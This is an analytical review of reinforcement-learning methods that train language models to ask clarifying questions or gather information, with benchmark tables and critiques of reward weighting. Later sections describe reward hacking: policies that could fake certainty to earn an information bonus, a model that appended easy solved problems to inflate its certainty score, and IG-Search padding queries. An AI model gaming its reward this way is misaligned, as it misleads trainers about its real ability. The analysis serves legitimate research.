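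Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 1,300 example conversations. They then trained and tested the models separately on each of three question sets. The questions in PACIFIC, the source of the tax example, are about financial tables and text, and 16% are ambiguous. Those in AbgCoQA are about passages, and 22% are ambiguous. AmbigNQ contains general factual questions, and 79% are ambiguous. Scores run from 0 to 1. They measure word overlap for PACIFIC and AbgCoQA, and exact matches for AmbigNQ.

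| Test | 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | CIGAsk, 3 billion | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | CIGAsk, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | 0.543 | 0.673 | 0.581 | 0.795 |
| AbgCoQA | 0.589 | 0.635 | 0.638 | 0.724 |
| AmbigNQ | 0.056 | 0.271 | 0.109 | 0.511 |

The largest improvement is on AmbigNQ, where most questions are ambiguous. This is partly because the fine-tuned models rarely asked for clarification. On PACIFIC they never asked, so they could only guess when a request was ambiguous, and any method that got them to ask would have helped. In an ablation at the larger size, the reward for asking mainly determined how often the policy asked, and the information gain made the answers after a question more accurate.

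The larger CIGAsk model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests in PACIFIC and 26.0% of the clear ones. The second figure looks modest, but clear requests are far more common. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, then

- ambiguous requests with a question: 0.16 × 0.873 = 14.0% of all requests
- clear requests with a question: 0.84 × 0.26 = 21.8% of all requests

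In about three in five of the conversations where the model asked a question, the request would therefore already have been clear. The same method did much better on this measure with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, and scored 0.774. Fewer than one in five of its conversations with a question would concern a clear request.

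All of these results come from a single random seed, so the contrast between the two models may partly be luck. The same caution applies to comparisons with other methods. On PACIFIC, CIGAsk scored 0.774 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.709 with Zephyr-7B, while earlier systems based on the same models scored 0.726 and 0.681. Li and colleagues also took the earlier scores from the original papers, which used different test procedures.

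Training models to ask clarifying questions did not make them worse at ordinary question answering. On two sets of trivia and factual questions not used in training, the larger model scored 56.2 and 25.9 when it had to answer directly, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 for the base model. When it was allowed to ask for clarification, it did so for 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions. For example, when asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year the user meant.

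### Asking the user or checking the records

Customer-service agents often lack information that the customer cannot or should not have to supply. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* measures how often this happens in τ-bench. GPT-5.5 examined every step in a collection of retail and airline conversations and labelled the cases where the agent lacked information. The researchers then checked and corrected the labels. The missing information was about the world in 89.1% of the 19,022 cases and about what the user wanted in 10.9%. In the largest group, with 6,438 cases, the agent needed to identify a customer, an order or a booking, which it could do with a lookup. In 645 cases, the agent asked the customer for a detail that it could have retrieved itself.

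These figures count steps, including many that the agent handled successfully, so they do not mean that 89.1% of failures come from missing facts about the world. They also depend on the setting, since customer service relies heavily on records, while a user who asks for a chart or a poem has most of the missing information. But the count helps explain why Deng and colleagues' agent improved so little even when it had the customer's full goal.

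The system in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, called PROUR, decides at each step whether the agent should ask the user, check the records or act. A frozen model guesses five possible goals for the user and proposes tool calls that would suit them. The program then estimates how probable each call is under each goal and splits the uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between the goals + uncertainty within each goal

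Here total uncertainty is the entropy of the action probabilities after averaging them over the goals. Uncertainty within goals is the average of the entropies calculated separately for each goal, and disagreement is total uncertainty minus that average.

Suppose a traveller asks for "a later flight", which could mean later the same day or on another day. Each reading points clearly to a different search, so each has zero entropy on its own, but averaging the two gives a 50/50 split, which has 1 bit of entropy. That whole bit comes from disagreement between the possible goals, and only the traveller can resolve it. Now suppose the flight is settled, but the agent cannot tell whether the ticket allows changes. Every reading of the request then gives the same even split between changing the booking and refusing. The entropy is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement between goals,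 so the agent should look up the fare rules.

PROUR asks the user when disagreement exceeds 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the records if the remaining uncertainty exceeds 0.20, and acts if it does not. It considers asking the user first because the right thing to look up may depend on the goal. The researchers chose both thresholds on 240 labelled retail steps. On 240 airline steps, the rule matched the labels better than a model simply prompted to choose, with an average F1 score of 74% against 54%. However, if all five guesses are based on the same misreading of the request, there will be no disagreement and PROUR will not ask.

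A second model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the questions. Its reward is the increase in the likelihood of the user's goal or, for a check, of the next tool call in a reference solution. A frozen model that can read the records but not change them replies to each check. The reference call is only one way to proceed, so evidence that supports another valid action may receive little reward.

The training set again consisted of 500 retail conversations, and the agent was again Qwen3-8B.

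| System | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Method of Deng and colleagues | 21.70% | 24.00% | 22.85% | 23.55 |
| PROUR, questions to the user only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| PROUR, checks only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| PROUR, untrained question writer | 24.35% | 20.67% | 22.51% | 27.48 |
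| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR averages 28.17%, which is 5.3 points above the 22.85% for Deng and colleagues' method, which the researchers reimplemented for this comparison. Questioning users alone accounts for 2.3 of those points, and adding checks accounts for the other 3.0. Checks alone helped a good deal with airline tasks but not with retail tasks.

The most direct evidence for the reward is the comparison with the untrained question writer. With the same agent and the same rule for deciding whom to ask, training raised the average from 22.51% to 28.17%. An untrained Qwen3-32B, nearly 20 times as large, reached 26.35% in the same role. Most of the improvement from training was on airline tasks, which the training set did not include. The same model writes both the questions to users and the checks, so the comparison does not separate their contributions to the improvement.

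Although the number of steps is low, each decision takes about 30 calls to the frozen model, and a task takes almost 12 minutes on average. Limiting PROUR to 16 decisions per task reduced the average time to just over 9 minutes, with a slightly higher success rate of 29.42%.

### A known answer during training

These methods score different things with different models, but they all compare the conversation with a text that a real assistant would not have.

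| Method | Text that the scorer must predict | Scorer | What receives credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | A response tailored to the user | Original model, frozen | Whole conversation |
| Wang and colleagues | The correct answer | Current policy | Each search |
| Deng and colleagues | The user's goal | Current policy | Each question |
| Li and colleagues | The correct answer | Frozen copy | Each question |
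| *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* | The user's goal or the reference action | Current policy | Each question or check |

The text of the true goal or answer is needed only during training, but this requirement limits which conversations can serve as training data, because records of real conversations seldom include a full statement of what the user wanted. Researchers therefore rely on test sets with known answers or on invented users. Li and colleagues also need a label marking each request as clear or ambiguous.

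The gold responses may not need to come from a stronger model. In an exploratory run, Andukuri and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write the gold responses, play the user and ask the questions. After one cycle of training, the model won 65% of comparisons with its original version, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the gold responses. But Llama was still given the user's profile when it wrote the gold responses, so the hidden intent had to be known.

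A single target answer suits some tasks better than others. When a user asks for a tax figure, there is one right answer, so raising its probability is progress. A request for a book recommendation has many good answers, and the gold response names only some of them. A clarifying question that leads to an equally good book outside the gold response could therefore lower the score.

*Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) scores conversations without a known answer. Its program simulates the rest of the conversation, has the model write its final response, and adds up the probability that the model gave to each word, with more weight on the words that matter most to the meaning. A conversation scores well if it leaves the model confident about the important words, such as the destination in a travel plan. Because there is no true goal to check against, a conversation that leaves the model confident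 about the wrong destination scores just as well.

Prism asked questions in an illogical order, such as proposing activities before the destination was settled, in as few as 11.5% of complex requests, compared with 30.0% for the best competing method based on the same model. The reward may have contributed little to this result, because Prism also sorts the missing details by their dependencies before it asks anything. Twenty people finished their tasks 34.8% faster with Prism than with an earlier model that asks its questions one after another.

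## Experiments on weighting the information bonus against task success

In theory, a small weight on the information bonus reduces task performance only slightly, while a large one can reward the model for asking the wrong question. The theory does not establish which weights are safe for a real language model, so researchers have trained models with different weights and with either the information bonus or the task reward removed. Kong and colleagues ran the widest set of these experiments with InfoPO, whose bonus measures how much a user's reply changes the policy's next action.

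The experiments used three sets of tasks. UserGym has eight simulated environments, including travel planning, persuasion and guessing games, and the policy trains on only five of them. In ColBench, the policy discusses a vague programming request with a simulated colleague and then writes a Python function, which hidden tests check. τ²-Bench is a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also act, for example by changing the settings on a phone.

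### How InfoPO combines the two rewards

InfoPO samples five attempts at each prompt and calculates two advantages. The outcome advantage applies to every word of an attempt, as in basic GRPO. The information advantage compares the bonus for one turn with the bonuses for all turns in the group, and it applies only to that turn. The program then adds them:

advantage = outcome advantage + β × g × information advantage

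g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

Here β is the weight on the bonus, s is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and T is the temperature. Kong and colleagues call g a gate. It falls from 0.5 as s increases.

Groups with identical outcomes were common early in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, they made up 31% of groups on ColBench, 38% on UserGym and 76% on τ²-Bench. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 35%, 42% and 81%. The outcome advantage is zero in such a group, so only the bonus and a small penalty for drifting from the original model determine the direction of the update.

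### The gate at the published settings

InfoPO standardises both advantages, so β × g is the weight of the bonus relative to the outcome reward. An attempt whose outcome is one standard deviation above average receives an advantage of 1, and a turn whose bonus is one standard deviation above average receives β × g. The table shows this weight for three values of s.

| Tasks | β | T | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
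|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserGym | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| ColBench | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.000005 |

Kong and colleagues write that the gate approaches zero as the outcomes become more informative. At these settings, that happens only on τ²-Bench. The gate there is effectively either on or off, because five attempts that each succeed or fail have a standard deviation of at least 0.4 unless they all end the same way. On UserGym and ColBench, the gate only about halves the weight.

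This means that the bonus does more than fill in for a missing outcome signal. Suppose that on UserGym, the 62% of groups with different outcomes all had a standard deviation of 0.5. The average weight of the bonus would then have two parts:

- groups with identical outcomes: 0.38 × 0.25 = 0.10
- groups with different outcomes: 0.62 × 0.13 = 0.08

Almost half of the bonus's influence would come from groups where the outcome reward already distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

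Kong and colleagues also varied β and found that performance was high and stable when β was between 0.1 and 0.5, but much worse at 2.0. With a temperature of 0.5, a β of 2.0 gives the bonus a weight of 1 when outcomes are identical and 0.54 when their standard deviation is 0.5.

The earlier chart example suggests why this might be too much. Two of four attempts ask about style, which doesn't affect the outcome reward, and two ask about the year, which decides it. Three attempts succeed. If the bonus has weight w after standardisation, the average advantages are:

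- asking about style: −0.58 + w
- asking about the year: 0.58 − w

The update favours the wrong question when w is above 0.58. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.43, so InfoPO's formula gives a weight of 0.15 when β is 0.5 and 0.59 when β is 2.0. Only the larger β crosses the threshold, which is partly luck, since the example uses invented numbers and measures information in bits rather than by the change in the next action. But the example shows that a bonus can be strong enough to reverse an update even when the gate is working.

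### InfoPO with parts removed

The table gives the average score over all the tasks. The competing methods use reinforcement learning with task rewards but no information bonus.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without standardising the bonus | 0.400 | 0.443 |
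| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Removing the outcome reward reduced performance the most. For the larger model, the information bonus alone produced about a quarter of the full improvement over the untrained model. For the smaller model, it left average performance slightly lower than before training.

That last result depends heavily on one task. The average combines 13 scores, 12 of which are at most 1. The other, for IntentionGym, where the policy clarifies vague requests, is a running total that reaches 1.89 and accounts for about a third of InfoPO's average. Without IntentionGym, the smaller model averages 0.220 after training on information alone, compared with 0.215 before training. Training on information alone seems to have improved some skills and worsened others. The share of programming tasks that passed every test rose from 15.3% to 28.5%, while success in the retail part of τ²-Bench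 fell from 22.5% to 15.2%.

(One of the larger model's results must also be wrong. In the run without the outcome reward, 34.2% of programming tasks reportedly passed every test, but the average share of tests passed was only 28.5%. The first figure can never exceed the second. Correcting it would change the overall average very little.)

The gate seems to matter almost as much as the bonus. Without the gate, InfoPO did slightly worse than the best competing method with the larger model and slightly better with the smaller one. Kong and colleagues found that removing it mainly made training less stable. Scores fell further from their peak by the end of training, and more runs collapsed, meaning they finished below half their best score.

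However, the experiment may not show that the weight needs to adapt to each group. If the version without the gate simply leaves out g, its bonus on UserGym is always weighted 0.5. That is twice InfoPO's weight when outcomes are identical and almost four times InfoPO's weight when the outcomes' standard deviation is 0.5. A lower fixed weight, such as 0.2, might have worked as well as the gate. Testing one would show whether adapting the weight helps beyond simply reducing it.

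The experiments also did not include a run of InfoPO with β set to zero; the smallest weight tested was 0.1. That leaves the competing methods as the comparison, and they differ from InfoPO in other ways. RAGEN, the best of them with the larger model, filters out some attempts and limits updates differently. The improvement from 0.410 to 0.455 may therefore not come entirely from the bonus.

On τ²-Bench, the larger model's success rates were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points above those of the best competing method. On ColBench, the average share of tests passed rose from 45.7% to 53.4%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the bonus helped mainly by supplying a signal when outcomes are identical, because groups with identical outcomes were most common on τ²-Bench and least common on ColBench. But the tasks differ in too many ways for these results to rule out that explanation.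 τ²-Bench has only 178 tasks and conversations of up to 50 turns, and Kong and colleagues gave the bonus its lowest weight there.

Results from two tasks without users are better evidence for the explanation. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, policies trained with ordinary group-relative methods collapsed into repetitive behaviour once whole groups of attempts failed, while InfoPO kept improving.

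The bonus didn't simply make conversations longer. On UserGym and ColBench, the number of turns rose early in training while the policy's messages became shorter. On τ²-Bench, where the untrained model's conversations were already long and repetitive, both turns and message length fell from the start.

InfoPO's training took about 1.63 times as long on average, because the program scores each next action with and without the user's reply. This scoring needs no extra conversations, which saves money when each conversation requires paid calls to a simulated user. The competing methods do not appear to have received the same extra training time in the comparison.

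### Learning when to ask and what to ask

Li and colleagues tested three rewards in CIGAsk: the outcome reward, the information bonus and the reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the financial questions in PACIFIC, removing the last two rewards separately and together. F1 measures the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

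| Rewards | F1 | F1 when it asked | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the information bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for asking | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The information bonus and the reward for asking contribute almost independently. Compared with the outcome reward alone, the information bonus adds 0.053, the reward for asking adds 0.061, and the two together add 0.112.

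The reward for asking and the information bonus also have different effects. Without the reward for asking, the policy asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests, and about twice as many of its attempted questions failed. It often wrote an imagined reply along with its question, or restated the request without asking anything. Without the information bonus, the policy still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

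The formula for the bonus explains why it does so little to make the policy ask. As noted earlier, standardising cancels the factor of 0.3 that Li and colleagues apply to each gain:

(0.3 × gain − 0.3 × mean gain) / (0.3 × standard deviation) = (gain − mean gain) / standard deviation

The weight that remains is 1, four times the highest weight InfoPO uses on UserGym.

The cancellation may be incomplete because the factor does not scale the fixed penalty of 0.3 for a malformed question. Suppose a group contains two good questions, with gains of 1 and 0.5 nats, and a malformed one. If the program standardises the penalty along with the gains, the good questions score +0.98 and +0.39 with a factor of 0.3, and +1.12 and +0.19 with a factor of 1. The factor would then affect how strongly training distinguishes between good questions, but it would not set the overall weight of the bonus.

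Standardising also makes the bonuses in a group average zero. Each question is compared only with the other questions in the group, so the bonus cannot make asking in general more attractive than answering at once. If only one of the five attempts contains a question, its bonus equals the mean and has no effect. This was probably common early in training, since the model that Li and colleagues started from never asked questions on PACIFIC. Something other than the bonus therefore had to get the policy to ask questions before the bonus could influence which ones it asked.

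The information bonus didn't make the policy more selective about when to ask questions either. By the earlier estimate, about 61% of the conversations in which the full version asked a question involved clear requests, compared with 53% without the bonus.

Accuracy after asking is harder to compare because each version asked about a different set of requests. By the same estimate, the version without the reward for asking asked questions in about 110 of the 1,952 test conversations, compared with roughly 700 for the full version. A policy that rarely asks may ask in the easier cases. The full version and the one without the information bonus both asked often, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

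The bonus made a larger difference to the 3-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues trained it with and without the bonus, rewarding it for asking questions in both cases. The two versions asked at similar rates, but accuracy after a question fell to almost zero without the bonus. The version without it apparently learned to ask without learning to get anything useful from the answer.

A test of the reward for asking casts some doubt on the exact size of these effects. With all three rewards in place, F1 was 0.702 when the reward for asking was 0.1, 0.795 when it was 0.3, and 0.703 when it was 0.5. Without the reward for asking, F1 was 0.736, so a small reward apparently worked worse than none. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or results vary a lot from run to run. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and F1 varied by up to 0.093 in this test, more than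 the 0.051 lost by removing the information bonus.

### Evidence from search and memory agents

Search agents also do best with both rewards. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) combines an outcome reward with a reward for how sensitive the agent is to the evidence it can access. Averaged over seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.372 with the outcome reward alone, 0.430 with the evidence reward alone and 0.504 with both. A 3-billion-parameter agent scored 0.336, 0.393 and 0.456, respectively. Wang and colleagues found the same ranking with the likelihood gain in place of the evidence reward.

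In *IG-Search* (2026), removing the information bonus lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 43.0% to 40.3%, with the largest losses on questions that require several searches. One version of the reward failed because the total bonus grew with query length. The model learned to write abnormally long queries, which made its searches worse. Designers therefore have to check how a bonus adds up over a whole message as well as its weight.

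*InfoMem* (2026) studies agents that read long documents in parts and keep notes. It compares giving an information bonus to successful attempts, failed attempts or both. When the outcome reward was also used, training was most stable if only successful attempts earned the bonus.

This result conflicts with the case for rewarding "honorable failures", in which the policy asks a good question but then makes a mistake. The source of the information may explain the conflict. A user's reply, such as "2019", is correct whatever the policy does with it, whereas notes from a failed attempt may contain the error that caused the failure. Restricting the bonus to successes also has a drawback, because a group of five failures again provides no signal.

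What a model is rewarded for being certain about can matter more than whether it gets a bonus at all. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also trained agents that keep notes. After each update, the program gives the model a fixed question about the notes and rewards low entropy in its response. The table compares versions of this question for a 7-billion-parameter model and documents of about 56,000 tokens.

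| Fixed question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, outcome reward only | 80.47% |
| What is the final answer? | 78.17% |
| What information is missing? | 82.02% |
| What is the progress so far, and what is missing? | 82.98% |

Rewarding certainty about the final answer was worse than giving no bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that this bonus encouraged the model to become confident before it had enough evidence. Yet larger drops in the entropy of the final answer were associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.54 between the change in entropy and accuracy). A measure can therefore predict success and still be a poor reward, because training may improve the measure without improving the answers.

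Liu and colleagues add the bonus to the outcome reward before standardising, so the bonus has more influence when the outcomes in a group vary less. Suppose the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the bonus's standard deviation after standardising is about 0.1. If the outcomes are all the same, it is 1. This method keeps the two rewards in proportion when outcomes differ, but magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences in the bonus when they don't.

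### Training on information alone

InfoPO lost most of its improvement without the outcome reward, but two other systems were trained without one. Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier only on the likelihood gain, and the customer-service agent it assisted completed more tasks. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* trained the question writer in its system, PROUR, in a similar way and reported a similar result.

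Both improvements also appeared on τ³-bench, a newer set of customer-service tasks, without further training. The agent succeeded in 17.0% of these tasks on its own, 24.3% with the method of Deng and colleagues, and 29.0% with PROUR. These figures include telecom tasks, a type of customer service not used in training.

Unlike InfoPO, both systems use a separate model to ask questions. Training changes only that model, so it cannot damage the agent's ability to use tools or complete a task. In InfoPO, the same policy asks the questions, uses the tools and gives the final answer. When Kong and colleagues removed the outcome reward, every update still changed all of these skills, but the reward no longer depended on whether the task succeeded.

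The rewards also differ in what they measure. Both systems use the likelihood gain, which depends on the user's true goal or, for PROUR's checks, on a correct next action. A reward based on the true goal already contains some information about success. InfoPO, by contrast, rewards any reply that changes what the policy does next, even for the worse.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the second difference matters more. They trained a single policy to search and to answer, and the likelihood gain alone did slightly better than the outcome reward alone. A separate model for asking questions is therefore not always necessary when the reward depends on the correct answer. But search agents do not have to manage a conversation or change a customer's records, so this might not hold in customer service.

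The clarifier of Deng and colleagues also has an advantage over CIGAsk in learning when to ask, because its training compares staying silent directly with the questions in the same group. CIGAsk standardises its bonus over questions alone, so it needs a separate reward to learn when to ask.

Training on information alone can help much less than asking questions at all. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, acted as PROUR's agent, it succeeded in 37.1% of τ-bench tasks without questions or checks. An untrained 8-billion-parameter question writer raised this to 46.9%. Using the trained 1.7-billion-parameter writer instead raised it to 48.2%, so training let a much smaller model do slightly better.

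No experiment has changed these design choices one at a time. Deng and colleagues propose training the clarifier and the agent together in future work. The agent would then probably need a reward for completing its task, and the designers would again have to decide how much weight to give the information bonus.

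## What happens when the model scores its own uncertainty

Kong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* score questions with the current policy, so each update changes both the questions and how they are scored. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* does the same in Twenty Questions, where the reward for a turn is the change in the policy's own log-probability for the secret word.

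The main worry is *belief collapse*, in which a scorer becomes certain without evidence to justify it. If this certainty earns a reward, the bonus can rise throughout training while the policy learns nothing about its users.

### Three ways to earn the bonus without learning anything

Suppose that half of the users who ask for the tax figure want 2018 and half want 2019. A self-scoring policy could then earn a bonus from replies that carry no information about the year:

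- **Certain after any answer.** The policy becomes 99% sure of 2018 whatever the user says.
- **Less certain before asking.** The policy spreads its belief evenly over four years, two of which do not appear in the company's table, and drops those two once the user replies.
- **Answers it expects to be decisive.** The policy asks "Is this for the current audit?" and becomes 99% sure of 2019 after a "yes" and of 2018 after a "no", although the audit has nothing to do with the year.

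The table gives the average bonus in bits. The last column assumes that the policy answers immediately, with probabilities that match its belief, and that its "before" belief matches how it would act after the placeholder text.

| Shortcut | Entropy reward | Likelihood reward | Action-change reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain after any answer | +0.92 | −2.33 | +0.92 |
| Less certain before asking | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
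| Answers it expects to be decisive | +0.92 | −2.33 | +0.92 |

The entropy and action-change rewards permit all three shortcuts, because neither depends on which year the user wants. The likelihood reward punishes false certainty heavily:

average = ½ × log₂(0.99 / 0.5) + ½ × log₂(0.01 / 0.5) = ½ × 0.99 − ½ × 5.64 = −2.33 bits

It does permit the second shortcut, because a low starting probability for the true goal leaves it more room to rise. In Deng and colleagues' method, all the questions in a group share one starting probability, so this shortcut can only make asking look better than not asking.

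A likelihood scorer can also respond to features of the text unrelated to the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) notes that language models' log-probabilities often change with typos or text length.

### How training could find these shortcuts

The most direct way for the training program to raise the bonus would be to adjust the model's weights so that the score itself goes up. Both Deng and colleagues and *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* prevent this by blocking gradients through the score, so the program treats the bonus as a fixed number and only makes well-rewarded questions more probable.

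Experiments on maths problems suggest that this precaution is necessary. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the models' own certainty as the only reward. Performance collapsed when they optimised certainty directly as a loss function, but the model learned reliably when they used it as a reward in group-relative training.

The policy can still affect the scores indirectly in two ways. It can write text that makes the scorer more or less certain. Also, a weight update that makes a question more probable slightly changes the probabilities that the model later supplies as scorer.

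Group-relative training limits the second route. The same version of the scorer evaluates every attempt in a group, so a general rise in its certainty gives none of them an advantage. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* makes a similar point about shifts in the scale of the scores. But a feedback loop can form when the policy writes the text that the scorer evaluates. InfoPO, for example, rewards a question when the next action is much more probable with the reply than without it. If training makes that action even more probable after similar replies, the next score will be higher, whether or not the action was right.

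### Replacing a frozen scorer with the current policy

Li and colleagues tested self-scoring by replacing CIGAsk's frozen scorer with the current policy. They kept everything else the same, including the outcome reward and the reward for asking about ambiguous requests. The table also includes the earlier run without any information bonus for comparison.

| Measure on PACIFIC | Frozen scorer | Current policy as scorer | No information bonus |
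|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.795 | 0.607 | 0.744 |
| F1 when it asked | 0.768 | 0.359 | 0.700 |
| Asked if ambiguous | 87.3% | 23.3% | 76.3% |
| Asked if clear | 26.0% | 9.8% | 16.7% |
| Mean training reward, steps 1–100 | 0.62 | 0.47 | not reported |
| Mean training reward, steps 200–300 | 0.78 | 0.53 | not reported |

The self-scored bonus was worse than no bonus, leaving F1 only slightly above the 0.581 of the fine-tuned model that training started from. Li and colleagues conclude that the score becomes unreliable when it changes with the policy, and that freezing the scorer gives a consistent basis for assigning credit.

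The result is a strong reason for caution, but it is weak evidence of gaming. A policy that had learned to exploit its own score should show a rising reward and falling accuracy. Here the reward hardly rose. (The reported figure is a single mean, so a rising bonus could have offset a fall in the other rewards.)

The damage also seems to have spread beyond the questions. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, it is possible to estimate the F1 of the conversations in which each version asked nothing:

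- frozen scorer, which asked in 35.8% of conversations: (0.795 − 0.358 × 0.768) / 0.642 = 0.81
- current policy, which asked in 12.0%: (0.607 − 0.120 × 0.359) / 0.880 = 0.64

Part of this gap is because the self-scoring version guessed at many more ambiguous requests. But even if all those guesses had scored zero, its F1 on the clear requests it answered directly would be at most 0.74, compared with at least 0.80 for the frozen version. The information bonus applies only to the words of a question, so learning to ask bad questions or to avoid asking would not explain why the policy got worse at answering clear requests. A general disruption of training fits better. The noisy bonus, with a weight of 1, may have pushed the shared parameters in unhelpful directions.

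Chance could also have played a part, because each version had only one run. The 0.188 fall in F1 is about twice the largest difference that Li and colleagues found when they varied the reward for asking, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. But the two runs began with the same scorer, because the frozen scorer is a copy of the initial policy, so it is odd that their average rewards already differed by 0.15 over the first 100 steps.

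Researchers could help separate these explanations by saving the questions from the self-scored run and scoring them again with the frozen copy. If the policy's own scores rose while the frozen copy's scores fell, the policy would have been exploiting its own scoring.

### Two clarifiers that scored themselves successfully

Neither Deng and colleagues nor *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* reports a collapse. In Deng and colleagues' run, the mean reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 nats per token by step 200 and kept increasing. In PROUR, it reached about 0.7 after 2,010 steps, so a typical exchange roughly doubled the probability of each target token.

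Successful gaming would also make the reward rise, so other evidence is more useful. Both papers plot the log-probability of the target before and after the exchange. In Deng and colleagues' plot, the value before the exchange fluctuated mildly, while the value after it rose further above that level. Their clarifier therefore did not earn its reward by becoming less certain before asking. Both clarifiers also helped agents complete more tasks, which the reward did not measure. Deng and colleagues took their results from step 670, a third of the way through the run, so those results do not show whether the increase in reward after that step was useful. PROUR's results come from the end of training.

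Neither the fixed target nor the length of training explains why self-scoring worked here and failed in CIGAsk. A target fixed by the true goal protects against false certainty, but CIGAsk also has a fixed target, the correct answer. Training length would suggest the opposite result, because the two clarifiers trained for 2,010 steps and CIGAsk for at most 300, at similar learning rates, which gave the clarifiers' scorers more time to drift.

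The clarifier's narrower task is a better explanation. Given a prerecorded conversation, a clarifier writes one question or stays silent. It never writes the user's goal, so the text that training makes more probable is separate from the text the scorer must predict. In CIGAsk, the same policy also writes the answers, so the outcome reward makes correct answers more probable both with and without the user's reply. This changes the information gain for reasons unrelated to the question.

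However, Wang and colleagues' search agents also wrote their own answers and scored their own searches successfully, so a single self-scoring policy can work, at least for search. Neither clarifier had a matching run with a frozen scorer, so freezing the scorer might have helped them too. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* defends its choice on principle, arguing that a frozen model's knowledge may differ from the policy's and that a question is meant to inform the policy that asks it.

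### Rewards for certainty alone

Researchers have studied self-scoring more thoroughly in mathematics, where some methods reward a model for being certain without checking its answer. Intuitor, a method from Zhao and colleagues, rewards *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the whole response.

Researchers used Intuitor to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 problems without using the answers. Accuracy on the MATH500 test problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% achieved when the same training rewarded correct answers. On a programming test, the model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell slightly, to 8.5%, when training rewarded correct answers.

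Zhao and colleagues also compared a frozen scorer with one that changed with the policy, and got the opposite result from Li and colleagues. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was highly predictable, so the certainty score rose while accuracy fell sharply. With the current policy as scorer, training stayed stable.

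The two findings are compatible because the rewards differ. Freezing a scorer stops it from drifting, but a policy can still exploit a poor measure. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the policy could choose the text on which the scorer measured certainty, so it could exploit the scorer even though the scorer was fixed. CIGAsk's scorer must predict a correct answer that the policy cannot choose, and appending easy text would not make that answer more probable.

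Later work found that the stability of Intuitor's reward was temporary. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with five rewards that need no correct answers. Four measured certainty, including the one from Intuitor, and the fifth rewarded agreement with the most common answer among several attempts. Performance rose at first, sometimes matching training with correct answers, and later fell. The decline took three forms:

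- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting worsened most slowly.
- **Very short answers.** A reward for the probability of the whole response favoured brevity, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.
- **Repetition.** Two rewards based on average entropy encouraged the model to pad its answers with predictable, repeated text.

Even with majority voting and the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, with accuracy falling while the reward kept rising.

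Their theory explains why. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts gives the most common answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. If training carried one update to its optimum, the new share would be

new p = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1, a share of 60% would become 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction as long as the most common answer stays the same. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is right, so training strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on 25 single problems, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer.

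### How far this carries over to users

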